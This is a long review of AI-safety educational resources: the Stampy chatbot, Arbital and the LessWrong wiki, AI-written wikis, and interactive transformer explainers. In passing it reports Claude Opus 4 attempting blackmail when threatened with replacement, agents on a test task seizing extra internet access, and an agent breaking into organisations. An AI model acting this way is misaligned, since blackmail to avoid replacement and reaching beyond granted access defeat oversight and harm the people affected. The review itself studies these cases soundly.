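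For AISafety.info's *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a reviewer watched all the screen recordings of the chatbot from early June to early August 2024. Many of the early ones were developers' tests. One person asked whether AI would kill everyone and got an error message. Another asked why people assume that future systems will be much smarter than humans, and had no reply after a few minutes. A third typed "What is instrumental convergence?" and got a generated answer, although the site had an article with that title.

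Some replies began "Based on the sources provided" even though the software had given the model no sources. The reviewer traced this and nearly all the other strange output to one fault in how the software summarised the conversation so far, and had worked out a fix. When a visitor asked what was behind the chatbot, it replied that it ran on Anthropic's Claude, then made up the visitor's next question.

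Most visits were brief, and few people asked a second question. But some visitors were clearly curious. One in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI wouldn't just change its own objective, and a game programmer in Cape Town wanted advice about moving into AI safety. The reviewer thought the answers to such questions were satisfactory, but this is one person's impression from watching the screen. To show that the answers were accurate, someone would have to check each citation against its source.

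### Have general chatbots overtaken it?

The students raised a version of this question themselves in 2023, asking, "Isn't this just Bing but worse?" They replied that their program was a highly specialised Bing with a slightly weaker model. In their informal tests, the program matched or outperformed GPT-4 and Bing because it started from better passages.

Most of that advantage has probably gone. General chatbots now search the web, so they use the same method on far more material, and they run on much stronger models than the GPT-3.5 behind Stampy's prototype. For a question about a recent model or a new law, a general chatbot with web search is the obvious choice. The site's fundraisers seem to accept that its chatbot needs work, since they want money partly to make it "actually useful" as an aid to clear thinking.

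Stampy can still offer a smaller collection chosen by people who know the field, and articles that others have read before publication. These help beginners who can't tell a careful source from a careless one, but the selection is a drawback for anyone who wants to hear from sceptics. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of chatbot on the same questions, so it is hard to say how large either effect is. An easy test would use fifty real visitor questions and have a few people check whether each cited source supports the sentence that cites it.

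### Money, visitors and upkeep

In mid-2023 the site had about 20,000 visitors a month across its addresses. Steven Kaas, who led the paid writers, reported 15,000 in the 30 days before the soft launch, but doubted that the figure meant much for the longer term. No comparable figure for 2026 seems to be public.

By late 2023, AISafety.info had listed its funding in an application titled *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*. It included about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a small funder, and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, all for writing fellowships. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for another fellowship. Five to ten people were working on the content remotely. The team also raised the possibility that even a successful site could do harm by convincing readers that AI will be very powerful without also teaching them that it is hard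 to align.

The site's funding later became much tighter. AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal, begins "Stampy is about to die." It puts normal spending at about $12,000 a month and current spending, with a skeleton crew, at $6,000, and shows $395 raised towards a goal of $40,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists two grants to the site in 2026, of $17,000 and $13,000, from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It isn't clear whether the grants came before or after the appeal. They total $30,000, which would cover five months at the lower rate and is less than the direct costs of one AI in Context film.

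The site was still running in March 2026. A copy of the front page from that month, in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, has a three-minute survey to help the team set priorities, and links for people who want to write or code. A team this small can answer comments and fix what breaks, but would struggle to reread 300 articles every time the field changes.

### Five articles on lasting ideas

A check of ten articles supports this, with one complication. The articles on lasting ideas are still current but can say little about opposing views, while the main article on forecasts covers opposing views well but is out of date. The texts don't include a last-edited date, so readers have to judge their age from the latest date mentioned. Most of the article text used here comes from a public copy of the site where the developers test changes, and the live site may be newer.

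Two of the articles mainly define terms. *What is AI safety?* needs no change. *Intro to AI safety*, an older article, describes the alignment problem as making sure that AI systems try to do what we want even if circumstances change fundamentally, which is still a good definition. It also says that existential risk has "recently" become a mainstream topic, a word that goes out of date unnoticed. It reports that many AI researchers consider the alignment problem unsolved and difficult, which is fair, though it would help to know what the others think.

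The explanation of the chatbot describes the method accurately. But the claim that Stampy uses a human-written answer whenever there is one was wrong in at least one case. In 2024, a visitor typed in the question about instrumental convergence and didn't get the human-written answer. The developers may have fixed this since.

AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit* argues that an advanced system would come to resemble a hive of thousands or millions of geniuses. It adds that such a system couldn't solve every problem, but it also credits the system with "perfect coordination". That is an assumption about how well many copies of a program would work together, and a sceptic could reasonably reject it.

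The most interesting of the five is AISafety.info's *What is instrumental convergence?*, whose explanation doesn't depend on when it was written. It clearly separates a terminal goal, which an agent values for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which is a means to something else. It then goes through five instrumental goals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects of an AI that wants only to make paperclips: staying in existence, keeping its goal, thinking better, improving its technology and acquiring resources.

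An earlier version from AISafety.info compared AI with people, who want different things but often agree on making money or going to college. The newer version ends with the claim that a goal-directed AI "would by default want to seize control of the world". It introduces instrumental convergence as a thesis but treats it as established by the end, without mentioning that anyone disagrees.

The peer-reviewed *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes one of the five goals, rejecting the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has it. Someone could reply, along the lines of the article, that the AI still wants paperclips before the change and can foresee that the change would mean fewer of them. The visitor from São Paulo was asking about this dispute,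 and two sentences would be enough to tell readers that the question is open. The other four goals don't depend on the answer.

### Five articles on progress and forecasts

Numbers go out of date faster. AISafety.info's *AI is advancing fast* describes progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, as "only modest" as of April 2025, and jokes that its writers haven't checked in the past hour. That description was fair then, since the best score in the test's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* by Phan and colleagues (2025), was 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% with tools.

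According to the same article, the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, so it roughly triples in a year. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. Both changes support the claim in the article's title, so the article now understates the case for it.

A companion piece on AISafety.info covers how quickly AI could go from human level to far beyond it. According to the piece, if effective computing power grew tenfold every year, it would take a decade to get from the equivalent of one person to the equivalent of everyone. The arithmetic is right, since ten tenfold increases multiply to ten billion. But the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, and more computing power doesn't automatically bring an equal gain in ability.

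AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* is the article that most needs regular care. Its editors have revised it at least once, as a comparison with AISafety.info's earlier version shows:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Short answer: within your lifetime" | Experts "on the whole" think it likely within your lifetime |
| Survey of machine-learning researchers, 50% chance | By 2059 | By 2047 for AI that beats humans at all tasks, and by 2116 for full automation of labour |
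| Metaculus median, first general AI system | 2031 (June 2024) | 2033 (July 2025) |
| Metaculus median, weakly general AI | 2027 (June 2024) | 2027 (July 2025) |

The revision improved the article. The opening is more cautious, and readers can now see that changing the survey question shifts the answer by almost seventy years. One of the two forecasts on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, had moved later, and the editors dropped a sentence saying that both were getting shorter.

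The editors present dissenting views fairly. The forecasts range from 2027 to "never", and the editors warn that people who expect AI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. But none of the dated forecasts by individuals is more recent than 2024, and nothing in the article is more recent than July 2025, so a reader in December 2026 won't find the forecast that Lifland and colleagues published the month before. In 2024 the researcher Andrew Critch gave a 45% chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026, a deadline that is about to pass.

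AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety* gives the whole argument in one essay. Its summary says that experts think companies may build smarter-than-human AI in the next decade. This is still true, but the timeline now seems long compared with shorter forecasts. The summary also says openly that experts disagree about whether people will lose control of such systems. The claim that humanity has no plan depends on what counts as a plan. The essay also makes a small historical error, placing AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol twenty years after Deep Blue's over Kasparov instead of nineteen.

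AISafety.info's newer *Intro to AI safety* covers the same ground in a series of linked articles. In its summary, AI "may" pursue its own goals, these "may not" match ours, and AI "may" defeat us. Its writers say they will "build a case" for existential risk, which is honest but different from representing the major positions. The front page puts the step about defeat more bluntly, as "AI can win a conflict against us", next to "Experts are highly concerned". Visitors who want to read on can click "I need more arguments", but there is no button for opposing arguments.

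## Concept wikis on alignment: Arbital and the LessWrong wiki

Arbital, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the programmer Alexei Andreev started in 2015, was meant to find out what each reader already knew and choose pages to match, whereas AISafety.info gives every visitor the same article on a topic. The company behind Arbital closed after about three years, but the site's pages on alignment are now part of the LessWrong wiki. Beginners who read them there may not realise how old they are.

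### How Arbital chose what to read next

Each page explained one concept. Its writer listed the concepts a reader had to know first and the concept the page taught. For every user, Arbital recorded each concept as "not known", "known" or "wanted", usually relying on questionnaires to find out what the reader wanted. Arbital then built a reading path in four steps:

1. List the concepts the reader wants to learn, and remove any she already knows.
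2. For each of the rest, find a page that teaches it.
3. Look up what those pages require, and repeat the process for anything she doesn't know.
4. Put the pages in order, so that she learns each concept before she needs it.

A page could also have "lenses", tabs that explained the same concept from another angle or for readers with a different background. Someone who lacked the prerequisites for the main page could open an easier lens instead.

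Arbital's showpiece was *Bayes' rule*, a guide to the law of probability for how far people should change their minds when they see new evidence. Readers choose one of four descriptions of themselves. Those who read algebra easily and want only the basics get one page, and those who want the basics at a gentler pace get three. Readers who also want to know why the rule matters get eight, and those who want everything get twelve. Buttons marked "Say what?" and "Go faster" let them switch along the way.

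The one-page version, Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, starts with a disease that 20% of patients have. A test comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. There is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, and a sick patient is three times as likely to test positive, so:

(1 : 4) × (3 : 1) = (3 : 4)

Therefore, three in every seven patients who test positive, or about 43%, are sick. The page then repeats the calculation for a group of 100 patients, in which 18 sick patients and 24 healthy patients test positive, and again with red and blue streams going over a waterfall. The longer paths have a separate page for each of these pictures.

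Readers liked the guide. The blog post *Back to Basics* (2018) recommends it to a friend, praising its diagrams and the way it adapts to a reader's experience. But Andreev could not tell whether the format had helped or Yudkowsky had simply written it well. The team could have tested this by giving some readers a randomly chosen path and then setting everyone the same problems.

### How an alignment page is laid out

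Yudkowsky wrote about 250,000 words for Arbital, mostly on alignment. His page on *Instrumental convergence*, a good example of his approach, begins with a traveller who finds huge pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller can't tell what the aliens were making, but can guess that they wanted to move matter and energy efficiently, because almost any large project would need that.

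The definition comes next. Yudkowsky calls a type of strategy convergent if, for at least 90% of possible goals, the best plan anyone could find would be of that type. He then corrects several misreadings:

- The claim covers most goals, not all of them. An AI with a limited task and a penalty for side effects might take only the resources it needed.
- A system needs no separate drive to acquire resources, just as airline passengers need no love of buying tickets.
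- A strategy has to beat the alternatives, not just beat doing nothing. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco would get you there, but so would paying $400.
- The claim doesn't predict what any laboratory will build, or say that the strategy is morally good.

He also explains that the way to argue against a claim of convergence is to describe a different strategy that would serve most goals better. This is more useful to a student than a bare definition. But the objections are mostly mistakes that Yudkowsky expects from readers, and he doesn't discuss any critic's argument. His notes to himself at the bottom include a reminder to make clear that convergence is a pressure on a system and not a decision it will make, which is probably the distinction a beginner most needs.

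### Why the project stalled

Andreev described Arbital's history in *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018), which Yudkowsky and the other two team members reviewed. For most of 2015, Yudkowsky designed features and Andreev programmed them, while almost nobody else used the site. Even Yudkowsky's colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took many months to start using it after they got access.

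In 2016 the team switched its main subject to mathematics, because it thought a site about AI safety alone would not earn wide respect. Nearly everyone the team asked wanted to read intuitive explanations of mathematics, but hardly anyone wanted to write them. At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers and perhaps 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' rule. The team spent a long time perfecting the prerequisite system on only about 30 pages. It raised $300,000 that August, then moved to online debate. *What's up with Arbital?*, an earlier statement from the team, says this didn't work either. Andreev burned out and his two colleagues left. At the end of 2017 he gave up on a third version, a blogging site for mathematicians.

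Yudkowsky disagreed about the cause. He replied that his design included rewards for writers, but the team ran out of time to build them, and he had never expected the unfinished versions to attract many users. This may be true, but it's hard to test because the team never finished the design.

One revealing reply to Andreev's account of Arbital came from someone who had agreed to think about writing for the site but contributed almost nothing. On a mathematics question site, he could help a particular person and be thanked for it. On Arbital, he would have had to imagine many different readers, and his page would have made sense only if other people's pages did too. These difficulties come from the idea of a reading path, so they would remain whatever rewards the site offered. An early builder of the Czech Wikipedia added that Wikipedia relies on a committed community that gives its members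 recognition and power, and that Andreev's account showed almost no planning for one.

### What LessWrong kept

By the end, Arbital loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could log in. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, an announcement from February 2025, explains that the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the public pages to the LessWrong wiki. Lenses, likes and pop-up summaries now work for new pages too. Reading paths and prerequisites survive only in limited form on the imported pages, and nobody can create new ones. A separate mirror of the old site shows the Bayes guide's branching instructions as raw text, with all the paths listed one after another.

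LessWrong allows edits to the imported pages, but is stricter about changes to the best ones, especially those written in one person's voice. This protects good writing, but it also keeps errors in place. The instrumental convergence page still says that "as of 2016" machine-learning systems don't seem capable enough to show the effect. Its last edit is dated 19 February 2025, around the time of the move, and a Social Science Research Council database lists it as Yudkowsky (2025), *Instrumental Convergence*. A student who cites that date would present a judgement about much older systems as recent.

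### Definitions, tags and votes

A LessWrong wiki page usually has a definition at the top and a list of forum posts below it. The old Less Wrong wiki was similar, and its *User Guide* told editors to think carefully before lengthening the short summaries. Lenses, by contrast, let someone who dislikes a page write a rival version in a new tab instead of fighting over the old one, and readers' likes determine the order of the tabs.

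LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ* says that any user can create a tag, apply it to a post or edit its description, although the site's staff review new tags and have the final say. Users also vote on how relevant each post is to a tag, and these votes set the default order of the posts listed under it. Votes from users with more karma count for more, so if few people have voted, one or two established members can decide which posts a newcomer sees first.

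This produces some odd results. One copy of the instrumental convergence page lists about 120 posts, the latest from March 2026. The first is a 33-minute draft by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow with a question mark in its title, so readers at least see some doubt about the idea. The highest-scoring post, with 362 points, is more than two-thirds of the way down. The last ten include AISafety.info's short introduction for beginners and the peer-reviewed paper that disputes whether rational agents will preserve their goals.

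Likes determine the order of pages on LessWrong's main list of concepts. Soon after the Arbital import, someone who had helped to set up that order said that he and one other person had produced much of it by going through the pages and liking the ones they thought deserved attention. This is a reasonable way to start, but a newcomer could easily mistake the order for the judgement of a large community. Many people don't get as far as using the list. A user in *what wiki editing features would make you use the lesswrong* complained that the link to the wiki leads to "a big, hard-to-read list".

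### One concept on three wikis

Wikipedia also has an article on instrumental convergence. It's fairer to treat Arbital's text separately from the LessWrong page that now contains it, because the posts below the text are much newer.

| | Arbital's text | LessWrong's list of posts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Mostly written by 2016 | 2009 to March 2026 | Updated to at least November 2026 |
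| Accuracy | Careful about exceptions | Varies from post to post | Sound definition, some sweeping quotations |
| Sources | Names a few key works | The posts themselves, some linking to papers | Dozens of numbered references, some incomplete |
| Critics | Expected misreadings only | Many, in no clear order | A few sentences |

Wikipedia is easily the most current. One of its examples is an AI that seizes the world's computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an editor has noted that AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The article also describes the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, in which agents assigned to solve test problems built themselves a message board and better internet access.

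The article presents that incident as a demonstration of instrumental convergence. The incident shows that today's systems sometimes seek general-purpose resources, which Yudkowsky, on his page, doesn't expect of 2016 systems. But convergence is a claim about many different goals, and those agents all had similar tasks. To test it, researchers would need to give agents very different goals and see whether they sought the same things.

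Yudkowsky is also more careful than Wikipedia about scope. Wikipedia quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell saying that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, though it then describes his later work on machines that would accept being switched off. A beginner could read Wikipedia first for the history and references, then Arbital for the exceptions. For opposing arguments, searching LessWrong's list for words like "against" works better than starting at the top.

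### A few authors, and ideas from before language models

The same few people wrote much of this material, so a reader can easily mistake one person's repeated view for agreement among several people. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano each wrote several of Arbital's most-liked pages. Alex Turner, who has published proofs about when agents seek power, wrote at least 18 of the roughly 120 posts on instrumental convergence.

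Most of Arbital's alignment pages also predate modern language models, but concepts go out of date more slowly than facts. For example, Yudkowsky's term "context disaster" describes a system that behaves well in training but badly in a new situation. LessWrong's team notes that people would now call this misgeneralisation, and the agent that ran past the coin is a simple case of it. The old explanation is still useful, but a beginner needs the new name to find recent work.

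This defence is weaker when a page's argument depends on a particular kind of machine. Yudkowsky's argument concerns an agent that efficiently pursues a fixed goal, and language models may not work like that. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail when threatened only with replacement, but GPT-4.1 almost never did. If both faced the same pressure, the difference came from their training, which the definition of convergence does not include. In January 2026 Turner published "No instrumental convergence without AI psychology", which suggests that one of the field's main theorists also thinks the details of the system matter.

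### Wikis that AI models write

Arbital never found the writers it needed, but language models can now do that work. They write all of Longterm Wiki, a site about AI and the long-term future. Its maker says a basic page costs $3 to $6 and warns that a percentage or grade without a citation may well be Claude's guess. A reader who misses that warning could mistake a guess for a research finding. Claude also writes the wiki's pages on Anthropic, the company that made Claude, so a second model or a person should check those pages.

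The largest experiment is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), an AI system writes the articles and makes the editorial decisions, and readers can suggest corrections but can't make them. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the site's articles with Wikipedia's. Those that carried Wikipedia's licence were on average 90% similar to the originals. The rest were 3.2 times as likely as the matching Wikipedia articles to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, and 13 times as likely to cite one they have blacklisted. The paper found 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi website.

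Those citations are a tiny share of the total, and the ratings come from the editors of a rival encyclopedia. The comparison also measures the quality of sources, not how many sentences are false, and a page can misstate the excellent papers it cites. A student can test an AI-written page in ten minutes by checking three of its claims against the cited sources. If the page has an edit history, the student can also check whether a person has ever corrected it.

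## Interactive explainers of neural networks

How a neural network learns is hard to picture from a wiki page's definition. On an interactive page, readers can train a small network themselves and check their understanding by guessing what it will do next.

### Predict, change, look again

The best-known interactive explainer is TensorFlow Playground, which Google researchers made for people who don't write code. It shows dots of two colours on a square, and the reader trains a network to tell the colours apart. As *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* (2025) describes, the reader chooses the pattern of dots, the number of hidden layers (those between input and output), the number of neurons in each, and the activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into its output. During training, the background changes colour to show the network's answer at each point.

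Suppose blue dots fill the middle and orange dots surround them. A reader removes the hidden layers, guesses whether the network can still separate the colors, and sees it fail, because a network given just a dot's two coordinates can then produce only a straight boundary. She guesses that a hidden layer will fix this and adds one with a single neuron, but the boundary stays straight. With three or four neurons, it closes around the blue dots. She then has to revise her idea that adding a layer was enough, because each neuron supplies roughly one straight edge and it takes at least three edges to enclose anything.

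Nothing on the page makes her guess first, though. Someone who only drags the sliders will see colours move and may learn very little.

The Playground also shows safety students that training data can leave a network's behaviour on new inputs undetermined. The network colours the whole square, including areas with no dots. With some patterns, restarting the training gives different colours in those empty areas, even though both networks sort the dots equally well. The same problem arose in CoinRun, where the training levels did not determine what the agent would do when the coin was somewhere new.

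According to *GAN Lab* (2018), a paper on a similar tool, Google put the Playground into a machine-learning course for its own staff and later opened the course to the public. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017), the paper on the Playground itself, mentions users' positive comments and playful experiments. These suggest that users enjoyed the tool but don't show whether they learned from it.

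### One sentence through a language model

Chatbots run on a more complicated kind of network, the transformer. *Transformer Explainer*, by Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), presents a page that runs GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in the reader's browser. The reader types some text and sees which words the model predicts are likely to come next. Willison (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, shows the model continuing "the sky is" with "blue".

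A longer prompt, "Data visualization empowers users to", goes through five steps:

1. The software splits the text into tokens. "Empowers" becomes two, "em" and "powers", so the five words make six tokens.
2. It converts each token into a list of numbers, an embedding, and adds information about the token's position.
3. In a step called attention, each token collects information from itself and the tokens before it. The model computes three new lists for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of "to" with all six keys and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Suppose these are 0.05 for "Data", 0.35 for "visualization", 0.05 for "em", 0.25 for "powers", 0.20 for "users" and 0.10 for "to" (invented numbers). The model then mixes the values in those proportions, so "visualization" counts seven times as much as "Data".
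4. A further set of neurons, the multilayer perceptron, processes the result for each token. Steps 3 and 4 make up one block, and this version of GPT-2 has 12 blocks, each with 12 sets of attention weights.
5. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would come next, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

For a token *i* with score *z*ᵢ, the formula is:

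*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here exp(*x*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*, and the sum runs over all the candidates. *T* is the temperature, which the reader sets with a slider. Suppose there are only three candidates, "visualize", "create" and "see", with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "visualize" gets a probability of 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 66.5%.

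| Temperature | "visualize" | "create" | "see" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Cho and colleagues report the probabilities that GPT-2 actually gave the same three words. They were 73%, 16% and 7% at a low temperature and 22%, 21% and 20% at a high one, with other words making up the rest. "Visualize" was 4.67 times as likely as "create" at the low temperature and 1.08 times as likely at the high one. By the formula, multiplying the temperature by 20 takes the twentieth root of this ratio, so the high temperature must have been 20 times the low one.

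Temperature only makes the model's less likely words more or less likely to appear. It doesn't change how the words rank by likelihood or add ideas to the model. People often call it a "creativity" control, and the slider is partly meant to correct this, but it doesn't always succeed. One person who had just used the page praised it for showing "how much creativity I want it to have".

### Showing one step or showing everything

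*CNN Explainer* (2020) similarly explains convolutional neural networks, which recognise images by sliding small filters across them. Its example is a network that labels a picture of a coffee cup "espresso". The learner starts with an overview of the whole network, then opens one layer, and finally sees the multiplication behind a single number.

The software engineer Brendan Bycroft took the opposite approach in a 3D model of a language model that lets the reader follow, in Bycroft's words, "every add & multiply". This is possible because the network is tiny. Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) reports that it has about 85,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The GPT-2 model in Transformer Explainer has about 124 million. Bycroft's network only sorts six letters into alphabetical order, so a reader can at least tell whether its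 answer is right.

Cho and colleagues object that Bycroft's page doesn't accept the reader's own text and that showing so much mathematics at once may overwhelm beginners. The second objection is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing Bycroft's page with their own. Someone who wants to program a transformer may well prefer to see everything.

### What the user studies measured

Cho and colleagues ran two studies of Transformer Explainer. In the first, 145 people compared it with a blog post, and 74% preferred the explainer. The study measured preference and ease of use, not learning. Some participants didn't know what to look at first, so the team added a card that takes users through the page in 20 steps and suggests what to click or change.

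The second study did measure learning. The researchers recruited people who knew little about generative AI but wanted to understand it, and randomly assigned them to the tool, a popular blog post or a video from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Participants had up to 45 minutes with the material and then immediately answered seven multiple-choice questions. The researchers analyzed results from 90 of the 128 people who started, excluding the rest for signs of inattention, such as rushing through the quiz or spending five minutes or less on the material.

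The tool group answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups (*p* = 0.021 for both). These tests were one-sided, meaning they could only detect an advantage for the tool. A two-sided test would roughly double the *p*-value to 0.04, still just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The tool group's advantage on attention, often the hardest part of a transformer for beginners, was not significant even with the more lenient one-sided test.

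The video group rated its understanding about as highly as the tool group did, but scored as low on the quiz as the blog readers. This looks like the illusion of understanding again. One viewer who had felt confident admitted to not remembering the details during the quiz.

It is less clear that the sliders caused the difference. Scores were comparatively low on the multilayer perceptron, the only topic without its own interactive part. This fits the idea that interaction helped, but the topic may just be harder to explain. Users rated the 20-step card as the most useful feature, and since everyone in the tool group had it, the study can't separate the effect of guidance from the effect of interaction. Two of the three instructors who helped choose the learning objectives co-authored the paper.

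Interaction didn't seem to add what Mayer calls extraneous processing here, though it easily could have, since every control on a page is one more thing to attend to. The tool group reported less mental effort than the blog readers and about as much as the video viewers. The two studies suggest that interaction distracts beginners when they have to work out where to start, and does much less harm when the page directs them. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence comes from the makers of one tool. A good independent test would give half the participants the same page and the same card with the controls locked, then ask everyone to explain a new example a month later.

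### Why Distill stopped publishing

For several years, Distill, an online journal of machine-learning research, was the natural place to publish interactive explainers. In *Distill*, the announcement of the journal's launch, Nielsen (2017) hoped for articles that would let readers work directly with the models being described. The founders expected that a proper journal would earn interactive articles academic credit, which would lead more researchers to write them.

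In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year break, which it now calls indefinite. The editors no longer believed in their original plan, because open-minded institutions already took good interactive articles seriously and publication in a journal did not persuade conservative ones. The real obstacle was producing them, which takes scientific knowledge, design skill and a great deal of time. Several of the volunteer editors burned out. Editors spent more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles, on top of their jobs, and had to coach authors whose work they might then reject. When editors published their own articles, critics accused the journal of promoting them.

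The editors recommended that authors publish on their own websites, using the journal's free template. Self-publishing is faster, but no outside reviewer has to approve the article, and an article on a company's site can look like the company's property. Much of the interactive writing on interpretability now comes from Anthropic, including the paper with the Dallas example, so beginners who read it learn about Anthropic's models from pages that Anthropic controls.

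### AI Safety for Fleshy Humans

Most of these pages explain how neural networks work and don't cover safety, but Nicky Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* is about safety. Case was already known for *The Evolution of Trust*, a popular online explainer game. She made the safety series with Hack Club, a community of teenage programmers, and released it in three parts between May 2024 and December 2025. The first part covers the history and possible futures of AI, the second covers the problems, and the third covers proposed solutions.

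In the introduction to the series, readers click on dotted phrases to open longer notes, hover over footnotes, and test themselves with flashcards, but they don't change a system and watch it behave differently, as they do in the Playground. It is closer to a well-designed illustrated essay. The flashcards use spaced repetition, which brings back each card at growing intervals, just before the reader is likely to forget it. This is a sensible way to help readers retain explanations that seemed clear when they first read them, though nobody seems to have tested whether readers of this series remember more.

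Case organises the subject around "logic", meaning step-by-step reasoning, and "intuition", meaning immediate recognition. Her problems of logic are instrumental convergence and goals that an AI achieves in unwanted ways. Her problems of intuition are prejudice learned from data, behaviour that fails in new situations, and systems that remain capable but pursue the wrong goals. This helps beginners distinguish goal misspecification from goal misgeneralisation. But it also suggests that misspecification occurs only in systems that reason step by step, whereas a chatbot can learn to flatter without such reasoning.

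Readers who discussed *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* on LessWrong liked it a lot but found several faults. One thought its framing confused the kind of AI people build with the kind of safety problem it has. The same reader objected to a footnote implying that machines became good at recognising images only in 2021, when they reached 95% accuracy. People don't reach 95% on that test with a single guess. With five guesses allowed, a trained person was wrong 5.1% of the time, and a program beat that in 2015. Another correction concerned "slow takeoff", which Case had used to mean exponential growth in AI's abilities. Safety researchers generally use it to mean progress that spreads gradually across the economy, which can still end in an intelligence explosion.

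The reader who complained about the footnotes also doubted the flashcards. Much of the introduction argues that AI safety matters, and memorising an argument is a poor way to decide whether it is right. Flashcards suit definitions of terms such as instrumental convergence much better than disputed claims.

Case is unusually open about outdated material. In May 2024 she wrote that image generators couldn't reliably draw four objects in a given arrangement. In December 2025 she kept the old examples, labelled the claim false and added a newer model's correct picture. She had planned to substitute a harder task, drawing a chessboard at the start of a game, but by then models could do that too.

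Her introduction still says that current AI is not a huge threat to jobs or safety, apart from deepfake scams, even though one of her updates slightly earlier on the page reports that an AI agent had broken into major technology companies and government agencies. The introduction also calls "Einstein-level" AI plausible within 30 years, which now seems a very cautious forecast.

### What a safety student still needs

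After an afternoon with the Playground and Transformer Explainer, a student should be able to follow the vocabulary of a basic interpretability paper. She will know what a token, a layer and an attention weight are, and that a model assigns probabilities to possible next words before the software picks one. She will also have seen that training works by adjusting numbers, and that programmers don't write the model's behaviour by hand.

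The explainer shows GPT-2, which is far smaller than today's leading models. Cho and colleagues say that running such large models in a browser is still technically hard and that long prompts would clutter the screen. The basic design is the same in larger models, but a learner won't see behaviour that appears only in them.

These explainers also leave out the later stages of training. GPT-2 learned only to continue text. Developers train modern chatbots further, on examples of good answers and on feedback that rewards some answers over others. Transformer Explainer shows a trained model with fixed weights, and the Playground trains networks on dots with known colours, so neither shows students how a model learns from rewards.

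These pages explain even less about agents. They show a model picking a token, adding it to the text and starting again, but an agent also uses tools, reads the results and acts over many steps. Understanding one next-word probability won't help a student much to explain why Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in Anthropic's experiment.

Some of this would suit an interactive page well. A CoinRun page could let readers choose where the coin appears in training, train a small agent, predict what it will do when the coin moves, and then move the coin. They could reproduce the failure and the partial remedy, and see where the remedy stops working.

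### Keeping the pages running

Cho and colleagues spent more than a year on successive versions of Transformer Explainer, which has had over 490,000 users. The cost of running such a page depends mostly on where the model runs. Transformer Explainer and CNN Explainer run their models in the reader's browser, so the host needs far less computing power to serve a million visitors than it would if the models ran on a server. TransforLearn, an interactive page about machine translation, needs a server, and Cho and colleagues report that it isn't available online.

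Distill's articles are still online although the journal has stopped publishing. Transformer Explainer's code is public, so other people could host a copy if its makers stopped hosting it. Case's flashcards depend on an outside company's app, but she also offers them as a file for Anki, a free flashcard program, so readers can keep the cards if the app disappears.

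## Neuronpedia and other browser tools for looking inside models

Transformer Explainer shows which words GPT-2 predicts, but not what the long lists of numbers in the middle of the model stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out, and Neuronpedia is a free website where anyone with a browser can look at their findings and test them.

### From activations to features

As a model processes text, each layer outputs a list of numbers for every token. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), who made a browser-based introduction to this subject for Google, call this list an activation. Anthropic's researchers began their work on Claude 3 Sonnet with the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across the whole list. Anthropic and others call these concepts features.

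To find them, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. It has many more features than the activation has numbers, but only a few are active for any one token. It rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. Training makes this score as low as possible:

*L* = Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

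Here *x*ⱼ is the *j*th number in the activation, *x̂*ⱼ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, which is never below zero. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by *λ*.

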